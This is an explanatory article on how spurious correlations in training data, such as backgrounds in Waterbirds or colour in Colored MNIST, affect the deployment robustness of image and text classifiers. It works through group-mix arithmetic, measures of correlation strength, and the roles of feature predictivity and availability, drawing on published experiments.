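# Using training-time correlations to predict deployment robustness

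## What is being predicted, and from what information?

A machine-learning model learns patterns from training examples and applies them to new cases. Some of these patterns hold only in the training examples, and a model that depends on them loses accuracy when the data change. Deployment robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy after such a change. Developers want to predict it before release, and the easiest information to get is the correlations in the training data, the record of the training run, and the model's accuracy on examples set aside from training.

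*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on three photographs of cows. The service labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label it gave was "mammal". The usual explanation is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can do well in training by matching the grass to the label. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on pictures of cows on pasture and camels on sand may take any animal on grass for a cow.

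Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new ones. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the region and its species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The scenery therefore probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also vary by location.

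### The basic terms

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In the camera-trap test, fresh pictures from the ten familiar places are ID and pictures from the nine new places are OOD. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on ID examples that the developers kept out of training. Deployment is the real use of the model, where the data may differ from the training set and from every test set.

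Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every example counts equally. Any pattern that lowers the average penalty helps, whether or not it will hold in deployment.

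A core feature, such as the shape of a cow, indicates the right answer wherever the model will be used. A spurious feature, such as the grass around the cow, goes with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. A spurious feature that a model relies on is called a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the distinction by splitting the input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label changes. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both datasets. Grass is a good sign of a cow for a farmer who will only photograph pastures, but the training set alone can't show whether the model will be used that way.

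The standard test case for these ideas is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from two existing photo collections by cutting out birds and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, while the remaining 5% of each appear on the opposite background.

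A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so bird type and background give four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this set with ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. It scored 100% on the training images in every group, so training accuracy did not indicate the low worst-group accuracy on test images.

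The background is a useful cue in training because water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and only 5% of landbirds. If a model treats bird and background as separate pieces of evidence, water in the background should multiply the odds of "waterbird" by 95/5, or 19. That factor hardly matters when the bird is large and sharp, but it can decide the prediction when the bird is small or blurred. In a deployment where birds appear on either background equally often, the correct factor is 1.

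### Three kinds of shift

A difference between training data and later data is a distribution shift, and it can take several forms. In one form, new kinds of input appear. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a tumour-detection task in which the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another. The images change between hospitals, but the definition of a tumour stays the same. The camera traps are another example, and researchers still use them to study this kind of shift. *WildIng* (2026) reports accuracy on the same familiar-location and new-location test sets.

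When only the mix of groups changes, every kind of input was already present in training, but in different proportions. One of the WILDS tasks is to identify how land is used from a satellite image. The training data covers both the Americas and Africa, yet a model was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If the model is used mostly on images from Africa, its overall accuracy will fall even though no type of image is unfamiliar.

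The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input has a different correct answer. This is rare in photographs, because a picture of a cow is labelled "cow" everywhere, but common in tables of facts about people, where the columns leave out things that affect the answer. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the difference to these missing variables and hidden confounders. Income prediction from census records is a likely example. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024), adding records from Puerto Rico to Californian training data made predictions of incomes in Washington state steadily worse. For predictions in Texas, the extra records helped at first and then hurt. These results would be expected if people of the same age, occupation and schooling earn different amounts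 in different places.

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the chance of each label given the input. New kinds of input change p(x) but not p(y|x), while a changed relation between input and label changes p(y|x). Spurious correlations can be confusing because the type of shift depends on what counts as the input. When the Waterbirds mix changes, p(y|x) stays the same if x is the whole image, because a gull pasted on a forest is still a waterbird. If x is only the background, p(y|x) changes a great deal. The same shift is therefore a changed relation for a model that uses only the background, but only a changed mix for a better model. Real cases also overlap, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, since a hospital or region may appear in training so rarely that it is nearly new.

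### The arithmetic of a changed mix

A changed mix is the one shift whose effect anyone can work out with a pencil. Take an illustrative Waterbirds model that scores 98% on images whose background matches the bird and 70% on mismatched ones. Let q be the share of matching images in deployment. Then

accuracy = q × matched accuracy + (1 − q) × mismatched accuracy

When q is 95%, as in training, accuracy is 96.6%. It falls to 84% if half of the deployment images match, and to 71.4% if only 5% do. Accuracy falls by 0.28 points for each percentage point drop in q, which is one hundredth of the gap between 98% and 70%. With more than two groups, overall accuracy is still the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share in deployment. This weighted average can't fall below worst-group accuracy, which is a good reason to report worst-group accuracy when the deployment mix is unknown. Sagawa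 and colleagues used the same rule to calculate average accuracy for the training mix. Their test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so they weighted each group's accuracy by its training share to get the 97.3% average.

The formula also shows that the average alone only loosely constrains accuracy on mismatched images. At q = 95%, an average of 96.6% is consistent with a mismatched accuracy anywhere from 32% (if the model makes no errors on matching images) to 100%. The model above, called A here, can be compared with a model B that scores 97% on matching images and 89% on mismatched ones, which also gives an average of 96.6%.

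| Share of deployment images that match | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 71.4% | 89.4% |

The two tie on held-out data and end up 18 points apart.

All of this assumes that accuracy within each group stays fixed while the group shares change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests cases where the rare group itself changes. One test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the label is hair colour, the spurious feature is sex, and blond men are the rare group. Of the blond men, it kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 59.8% worst-group accuracy, against 89.3% with the original data.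 A similar change to Waterbirds, with waterfowl in the rare training group and seabirds in the rare test group, lowered accuracy far less, to 91.7% from 94.1% on the original images with some wrong species labels corrected. The formula's arithmetic is sound in both cases, but 89.3% was the wrong accuracy to put into it for the changed CelebA test set.

### What a forecaster may know

Dataset statistics are the easiest information to obtain for a forecast, provided that somebody has labelled the relevant feature. CelebA's images carry labels for hair and sex, for example, so anyone can count the 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the harm from a correlation depends on its strength, on how easily the model can learn the spurious feature, and on how easily it can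 learn the real task. Dataset statistics measure only the correlation's strength, because the other two factors also depend on the model. In their example, a model receives greyscale images, so it cannot use colour even if colour tracks the label closely.

Signals from training, such as how the loss on individual examples falls, take little extra computation to collect because the run already produces them. They can contain information that the dataset lacks. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on the same data with different learning rates (the size of each update step), and the networks with large rates relied less on spurious features.

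Measuring held-out accuracy requires labelled examples that the developers then cannot train on. It is also imprecise for rare groups. A random fifth of a set like Waterbirds would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, so one image would change that group's accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

After that, the forecaster needs information from outside the training source. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by whether the evaluator has labelled OOD data, unlabelled OOD data or none. It describes a diagnostic model trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai that a hospital in Guangzhou would like to use. The hospital has plenty of scans but lacks diagnoses for them. Unlabelled scans can show that the inputs look different, but without some further assumption they cannot show that the relation between scan and diagnosis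 has changed, because that relation involves the labels.

Labelled OOD data are the hardest to get, because experts usually have to supply the labels. Biologists sort camera-trap pictures by hand, and Beery and colleagues say the time this takes severely limits how much data biologists can use. Labels let researchers measure OOD performance instead of predicting it, but only in the places the labels cover.

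### Ranking, estimating and flagging

People use "prediction" for three different tasks. Ranking means predicting which of several models will do best in deployment. Estimating means predicting a model's deployment performance as a number, such as 84%. Flagging means predicting where a particular model will go wrong.

A method that predicts one of these well may not predict the others well. If ten models each lose exactly 20 points in deployment, held-out accuracy ranks them perfectly but overstates each model's deployment accuracy by 20 points. A milder form of this pattern often occurs and is called accuracy on the line, in which ID and OOD accuracy across many models lie near one rising line. Much of the research on unlabelled data aims only to predict the ranking. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods on 29 OOD datasets and found that few such methods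 can give an accuracy directly. It therefore scored the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the models matches the true order and −1 when it is reversed. The order may be enough for a developer choosing among finished models, but a hospital deciding whether to use one model at all needs to know that model's accuracy.

An accurate estimate can hide a failure. If the groups in Waterbirds appeared in the same proportions in deployment as in training, a forecast of 97.3% accuracy for the network of Sagawa and colleagues would be right, but the network would still mislabel 40% of the waterbirds on land. A flag names the group and the feature. It might say that this model will miss waterbirds in forests, or that a medical model will miss a collapsed lung in a patient who does not yet have a chest tube. A flag can be correct without a percentage, and someone who understands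 how the training data came about can sometimes raise it before training starts. To turn the flag into an expected loss of accuracy, the forecaster still needs the model's accuracy on that group and the group's share in deployment.

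## Does a stronger misleading correlation in the training data mean a worse failure later?

Within one task, a stronger misleading correlation usually does mean a worse failure. When researchers strengthen the correlation between a spurious feature and the label in one dataset, models trained on it tend to do worse once that correlation breaks. But correlation strength is a poor guide to how failures will compare across tasks. Two models trained on different tasks can have the same correlation strength in their training data and almost the same held-out accuracy, yet one scores 10% after the correlation reverses and the other 66%.

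### Measuring the strength

The simplest measure of correlation strength is the agreement rate, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) uses this definition for tasks with two labels and two feature values, where a rate of 0.5 means no correlation. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) measures agreement separately within each class, as does the 95% figure for Waterbirds.

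An agreement rate doesn't account for class balance. About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so a model that always answers "landbird" is right 77% of the time. A model that follows the background is right 95% of the time, a gain of 18 points. With the same agreement rate and equal numbers of each bird, the gain would be 45 points.

Mutual information takes class balance into account. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label disappear once the feature is known:

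I(Y; A) = Σ p(y, a) × log₂ [ p(y, a) / (p(y) p(a)) ]

Here y is the label and a is the value of the spurious feature. When the two labels are equally common and the feature agrees with the label at rate p in each class, the mutual information between y and a is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 bits at 50% agreement, 0.53 at 90% and 0.71 at 95%. In Waterbirds, the background and the label share about 0.54 bits, so by this measure Waterbirds at 95% is about as strongly correlated as a balanced dataset at 90%. Mutual information doesn't distinguish a correlation from its reverse. Agreement of 10% also gives 0.53 bits, so a training set with 90% agreement and a deployment set with the cue reversed get the same score.

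Minority group size is the number of examples that go against the correlation, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Doubling the dataset while keeping its proportions would double this count and leave the other two measures unchanged. The count doesn't show how many examples follow the correlation.

None of these numbers measures whether the correlation varies between sources. A pooled agreement rate of 80% could come from two hospitals at 80% each, or from one at 70% and one at 90%. In the second case, the training data already contain evidence that the feature is unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed IRM, a training method that penalises features when the best classifier built on them differs between sources.

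### The Colored MNIST calculation

The same paper introduced Colored MNIST, a test whose right answer can be worked out by hand, built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, but the designers flip 25% of the labels at random, so digit shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green so that, in training, colour matches the label more often than shape does. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training source, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data.

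In the simpler case of a single source, suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and is independent of shape once the label is known. Shape is right three times for each time it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 3. Colour multiplies the odds by 9. When the two indicate the same label, the odds in its favour are 27 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in favour of the label that colour indicates. The most accurate predictor for the training data therefore always chooses the label that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence.

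| Which cue matches the label | Share of training images | Share when colour agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Following colour gives 90% accuracy in training and 10% in the test (the sum of the first two rows). Following shape gives 75% in both (the sum of the first and third rows).

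Let p be the rate at which colour agrees with the label in training. Colour multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) and shape multiplies them by 3, so colour outweighs shape once p passes 75%. At p = 74%, the best predictor follows shape and scores 75% whatever happens to colour later. At p = 76%, it follows colour, which gains one point of held-out accuracy but drops its accuracy to 10% in the test. The best predictor's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore changes abruptly when p passes 75%, and increasing p further has no effect on it. Following colour still beats following shape in any deployment where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time.

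Real networks match this calculation closely. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, built a version with only the digits 0 and 1, in which shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and colour agreed with it 90% of the time. Ordinary training reached 90% accuracy on held-out images and 10% when the colours were reversed, with almost no variation over ten runs.

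### Experiments that raise the strength

A network that learns gradually from imperfect signals need not switch from shape to colour all at once. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) simulated a task in which shape alone gives about 85% accuracy, and raised the agreement between colour and label in training from 0.5 to 0.98. Training accuracy rose towards 99%, while accuracy on reversed colours fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%. The direction matches the calculation, but the test colours also became more misleading as training agreement rose. At 0.98 agreement in training, colour agreed with only 2% of test labels, so even a model with a fixed reliance on colour would have lost accuracy.

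Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, avoided this problem by testing every model on data where the spurious feature never agrees with the label. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST digits and a two-valued feature that imitates a background colour. As agreement in training rose from 0.5 to 1, accuracy on this test data fell progressively. The digits were correctly labelled, so the classifier could have ignored the background.

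Ming and colleagues studied a related problem, detecting inputs that belong to none of a model's classes. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested them on landscapes and water scenes without birds. The detector accepts an image as familiar if its score passes a threshold, set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

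| Unfamiliar images | Agreement 0.5 | Agreement 0.7 | Agreement 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| General scenes (iSUN) | 19.69% | 43.22% | 57.40% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. It is flat after 0.7, and the 14.5-point rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is less than two standard errors, because the standard deviations are 12 to 13 points over only four runs. The rise for general scenes is about four standard errors. The detector also passed about 60% of the birdless landscapes even when the background had no correlation with the label.

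Researchers use the word "strength" loosely, and *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) is an example. The researchers mixed target sounds such as coughing with backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, then gave models one or five labelled clips per class. The accuracy gap between familiar and changed backgrounds grew with what they call correlation strength, which is the loudness of the background. A louder vacuum cleaner accompanies coughing no more often than a quiet one, so this experiment is about availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature. In a separate test, they made every background in one class's labelled clips appear with all the other classes in the test clips, and every method lost more accuracy. This made the deployment data harsher but didn't change the training data.

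Misleading cues can also differ in how often they appear. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted actors' names into film reviews, pairing Morgan Freeman with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. The names agreed with the label in 100% of cases in one training source and 85% in the other. When the researchers kept those rates fixed but raised the share of reviews with an inserted name from 10% to 25%, the average accuracy lost to a misleading name grew from 16.0 to 29.1 points. Mutual information over all reviews would reflect this change, but an agreement rate computed only on reviews that contain a name would not. The loss did not always increase with the share of reviews containing a name, however, since it was 18.6 points in their main experiment, where the share was 5%.

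### Why a model uses a feature it does not need

In Colored MNIST, models rely on colour because it makes them more accurate on the training data. It is harder to explain why models rely on the background in photographs of birds, since a bird's shape nearly always identifies its type and a model could reach full accuracy without the background. Nagarajan and colleagues studied this problem in deliberately easy tasks, where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it. They found two mechanisms that lead models to rely on the misleading feature anyway.

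The first is geometric. A max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to do this with core features alone grow with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain more difficult cases. Suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass. A classifier can put some weight on grass to fit the majority, and then needs only small core weights to fit the few cows elsewhere. Its weights are smaller overall than if it fit every cow by shape.

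Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound on w approaches 1. Reversing the background subtracts 2w from the margin of an example that used to benefit from it. An example with a margin of 1 is therefore misclassified once w exceeds 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w towards 0.

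The other mechanism comes from stopping training after a finite time. Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the problem to four points, with two labels and two backgrounds for each. The max-margin classifier for these points ignores the background, but gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, approaches it slowly. Early on, all examples have about the same loss, so they contribute about equally to each update. If a background feature takes values +1 and −1 and matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the average push on it is 2p − 1, which is 0 when p = 0.5 and 0.8 when p = 0.9. The push on the core feature is 1. Later updates reduce the background's share, but they shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of the background's contribution to the core's has an upper bound proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t, where t is training time. Going from a thousand units of time to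 a million only halves that bound.

To see whether this happens in neural networks, they made a control dataset with equal numbers of matching and mismatching copies of the same images. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatching ones by 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new images, so the geometric mechanism can't explain any difference. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. So agreement rate matters even when the number of distinct minority examples stays the same, and a forecast based only on the minority count would leave out this effect.

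The effect of having few minority examples depends on model size. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging a network well beyond the size needed to fit all its training data can raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error. A network that large can rely on the background for the majority and memorise the exceptions, which is easy when there are only 56. The Waterbirds network described earlier fits this account, since it was perfect on every training group but not on the test images. Giving minority examples more weight does little once the model fits them, because their loss is near zero. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked better, despite the lost data.

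Later work supports the advice about discarding data more clearly than it supports a general rule about model size. Jiang and Teney trained classifiers on top of a network already trained on other images, using many datasets resampled from CelebA. Averaged over those datasets, worst-group error was 49.8% when they discarded majority examples and 52.4% when they repeated minority examples. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is an indoor or outdoor setting, the figures were 40.1% and 45.1%. Abu Ayoub and colleagues applied one simple classification rule to encoders ranging from a four-layer network to a model with 7 billion parameters. With five labelled clips per class, the accuracy gap between familiar and changed backgrounds was 10.8 points for the smallest encoder and 9.7 for the largest. Accuracy on changed backgrounds rose from 61.2% to 85.0%,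 so the largest encoder was much more accurate but almost as sensitive to the change. The encoders also differ in training data, so this is a looser test of size than enlarging one network on one dataset.

### Choosing a training method from dataset statistics

If correlation strength, minority size and the other factors determine how training fails, a developer might be able to use them to choose a training method before training a model. In OOD-Chameleon, Jiang and Teney tried to learn how to make that choice from examples. They resampled existing datasets into hundreds of new ones with known amounts of spurious correlation, class imbalance and feature imbalance. On each, they ran five methods: ordinary training, Group DRO, repeating minority examples, discarding majority examples, and logits adjustment, which requires a wider margin for rare groups. They then trained a small network to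 predict which methods would come within five points of the best. Its inputs were the three imbalances, the number of examples, the number of input dimensions and an estimate of availability.

The selector, trained only on CelebA variants, transferred to MetaShift. These are its average worst-group errors, with the same pretrained image network throughout:

| Choice of method | CelebA variants | MetaShift variants |
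|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary training | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always discard majority examples | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| OOD-Chameleon's choice | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each dataset, known afterwards | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The statistics contain useful information, but most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from always discarding majority examples. The selector adds one or two points to that. In the synthetic tests, removing the number of input dimensions from the selector's inputs reduced performance most, followed by removing availability and then the agreement rate, so correlation strength was not its most informative input.

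When the selector predicted each method's error and chose the lowest, it found a suitable method for 53.6% of the CelebA variants, compared with 75.0% when it only sorted methods into suitable and unsuitable. Ranking the methods was easier than estimating their errors. The selector also depends on balanced test sets with two classes and on labels for the spurious feature, although an appendix tests estimated labels. Jiang and Teney suggest trying real datasets such as WILDS next. Even with a well-chosen method, the model is wrong on nearly half of the worst group in the CelebA variants, so a good choice of method doesn't guarantee that the model can be deployed.

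### The same strength in different tasks

Puli and colleagues' experiments are directly comparable because three of their datasets had 90% agreement in training and 10% in testing. In the X-ray set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, so traces of the source predicted the diagnosis. The last column follows from the weighted-average formula for a changed mix, assuming accuracy on matching and mismatching images stays fixed.

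| Dataset | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy after reversal | Implied gap between matching and mismatching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 90% | 10% | 100 points |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 65 points |
| Waterbirds (their own split) | 91% | 66% | 31 points |

The agreement rate is identical and held-out accuracy differs by two points at most, yet the outcomes differ by 56 points. The strength of the core feature probably explains much of this. In Colored MNIST, shape alone predicts the label 75% of the time. For Waterbirds, a model trained without any background correlation reached 90% accuracy, so the bird is about as good a cue as the background, and the network gains less by relying on the background instead. Puli and colleagues could not build a comparable model for the X-rays, because hospitals do not record all the factors that leave marks on an image. The datasets also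 differ in size and the networks in design, so we can't attribute the whole difference to one cause.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested the role of the core feature more directly. They inserted marker words into texts so that the words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, and then reversed the link completely. Held-out accuracy with ordinary training was between 81.0% and 81.4% on all three of their tasks. After the reversal it was 11.7% for judging whether book reviews were helpful, 14.7% for film genres and 41.7% for news topics. The news task has four classes and the others two, which may account for some of its advantage. They also flipped different shares of the training labels, which weakens the evidence in the text and leaves the marker words as reliable as before. Accuracy after reversal, averaged over the correlation strengths they tried,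 was:

| Training labels flipped | News topics | Film genres | Helpful reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| 10% | 64.5% | 35.0% | 24.8% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 14.9% | 11.2% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 7.5% | 6.1% |

From the top to the bottom of each column, the failure gets much worse while the spurious correlation stays the same. Ordinary training here adjusted only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, so the results might differ if the whole model were trained.

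The same researchers found that accuracy varied widely when they used a naturally occurring correlation. They trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, with gender matching the profession's majority gender in 99% of cases in one source and 80% in the other. With gender reversed in the test, accuracy ranged from 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals to 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. Average accuracy was lower for similar professions (28.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4%), as one would expect if the biographies of attorneys and paralegals contain little besides gender to separate them. But accuracy did not consistently rise as the professions became less similar. The least similar pair, rappers and nurses, reached only 52.7%.

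A measured correlation of zero doesn't guarantee robustness either. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, with no correlation between tint and animal. When every test image was greenish, a standard image network lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They traced the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which people would be unlikely to think of measuring.

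A developer can therefore use correlation strength to compare versions of one dataset, for example before and after adding photographs of waterbirds on land, and expect the version with the weaker correlation to lead to better performance in deployment. To apply a number from one task to another, the developer also needs to know how accurate the core feature would be on its own and the agreement rate in deployment. Ordinary training on a correlated dataset doesn't isolate the core feature's accuracy, because the model learns both features together, and the developer can't get the deployment rate from the training data.

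## Which correlated features will a network use, and can this be known early?

A spurious feature can agree with the label in every training example and still do no harm if the core feature is easier for the network to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with a dataset called Dominoes. Each image has a spurious picture above a core one, and in training either is enough to predict the label. In one version, every coat has one handwritten digit above it and every dress has another. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on six such pairings and then tested it on images with the upper half blanked out.

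| Core picture | Spurious picture | Easier to learn | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the core alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Planes and cars | Core | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Clothing | Digits | Spurious | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters | Planes and cars | Core | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters | Digits | Spurious | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Digits | Planes and cars | Core | 99.74% | 99.5% |
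| Digits | Japanese characters, one of them marked with a white patch | Spurious | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The correlation is 100% in every row, and held-out accuracy is at least 98.9%. Yet when clothing was the core feature and the upper half of the image was blanked, one network classified the clothes almost perfectly and the other did no better than guessing. A developer who compared those two networks by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Blanking the upper half only removes the misleading cue. Swapping the digits instead would probably have pushed the worse network's accuracy towards 0%.

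Murali and colleagues judged which picture was easier by the average number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. Digits scored 2.2, clothing 3.9, Japanese characters 5 and planes and cars 6.8. Each score is measured on one set of pictures alone, so a developer could obtain it before training on the combined images. The scores predict the result in the first five rows. The last row is less clear, because its 68.78% is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The white patch scored 1.1, close to the digits' 2.2, and Murali and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights relied on different features. When two features are about equally easy, the scores can't predict which one a particular run will use.

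They call a spurious feature harmful for a given network if breaking its link with the label would make the label harder for that network to predict, and benign otherwise. The same feature can be harmful for one network and benign for another. In their example, the task is to sort digits into even and odd, and every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner while every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can use the patch's position, but a network that processes each part of the image separately and ignores where the parts were can't.

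### Predictivity and availability

Dominoes holds one property of a feature fixed and varies another. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, named the two properties and varied both. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, apart from its predictivity. They generated artificial data in three steps:

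1. Pick a label y, either −1 or +1.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and predictivity is how often that guess is right. A μ of 1.28 gives 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.
3. Combine the numbers into an input of 100 values, x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c, where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α values set how large each feature is in the input.

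Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available and leaves its predictivity unchanged, because the sign of z_s stays the same.

The core feature's predictivity was 90% throughout, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. Some use of the shortcut is then correct, since it adds evidence. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the best possible classifier gives z_c a weight proportional to μ_c − 0.6μ_s, or 0.66, and z_s a weight proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c, or 0.27. To find out whether a network uses the shortcut too much, Hermann and colleagues compared it with this best classifier. They had the network classify 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of z_s and z_c. If m_s is the share of points where its answer matches the sign of z_s, and m_c the share where it matches the sign of z_c, their measure amounts to

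reliance = |2m_s − 1| − |2m_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. A network that matches the shortcut on 90% of points and the core feature on 60% has a reliance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A positive shortcut bias means the network gives the shortcut too much weight, though it may still use the core feature more.

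When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, networks relied on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. On data where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, adding layers increased the bias toward the shortcut. Linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, was enough to produce it.

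The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers, and used size to set each shape's availability. With the circle four times as available as the square, ResNet-18 showed a shortcut bias towards the circle even when the square was more predictive. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be one reason networks rely on them.

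Hermann and colleagues derived how predictivity and availability trade off in very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their sizes in the input. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger α × μ, where α is the feature's size in the input and μ is a measure of its predictivity. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the ReLU network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large as the core feature in the input. The result is a guide only to the direction of the effect, because the proof assumes little spread within each class and approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a polynomial, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth-order derivative.

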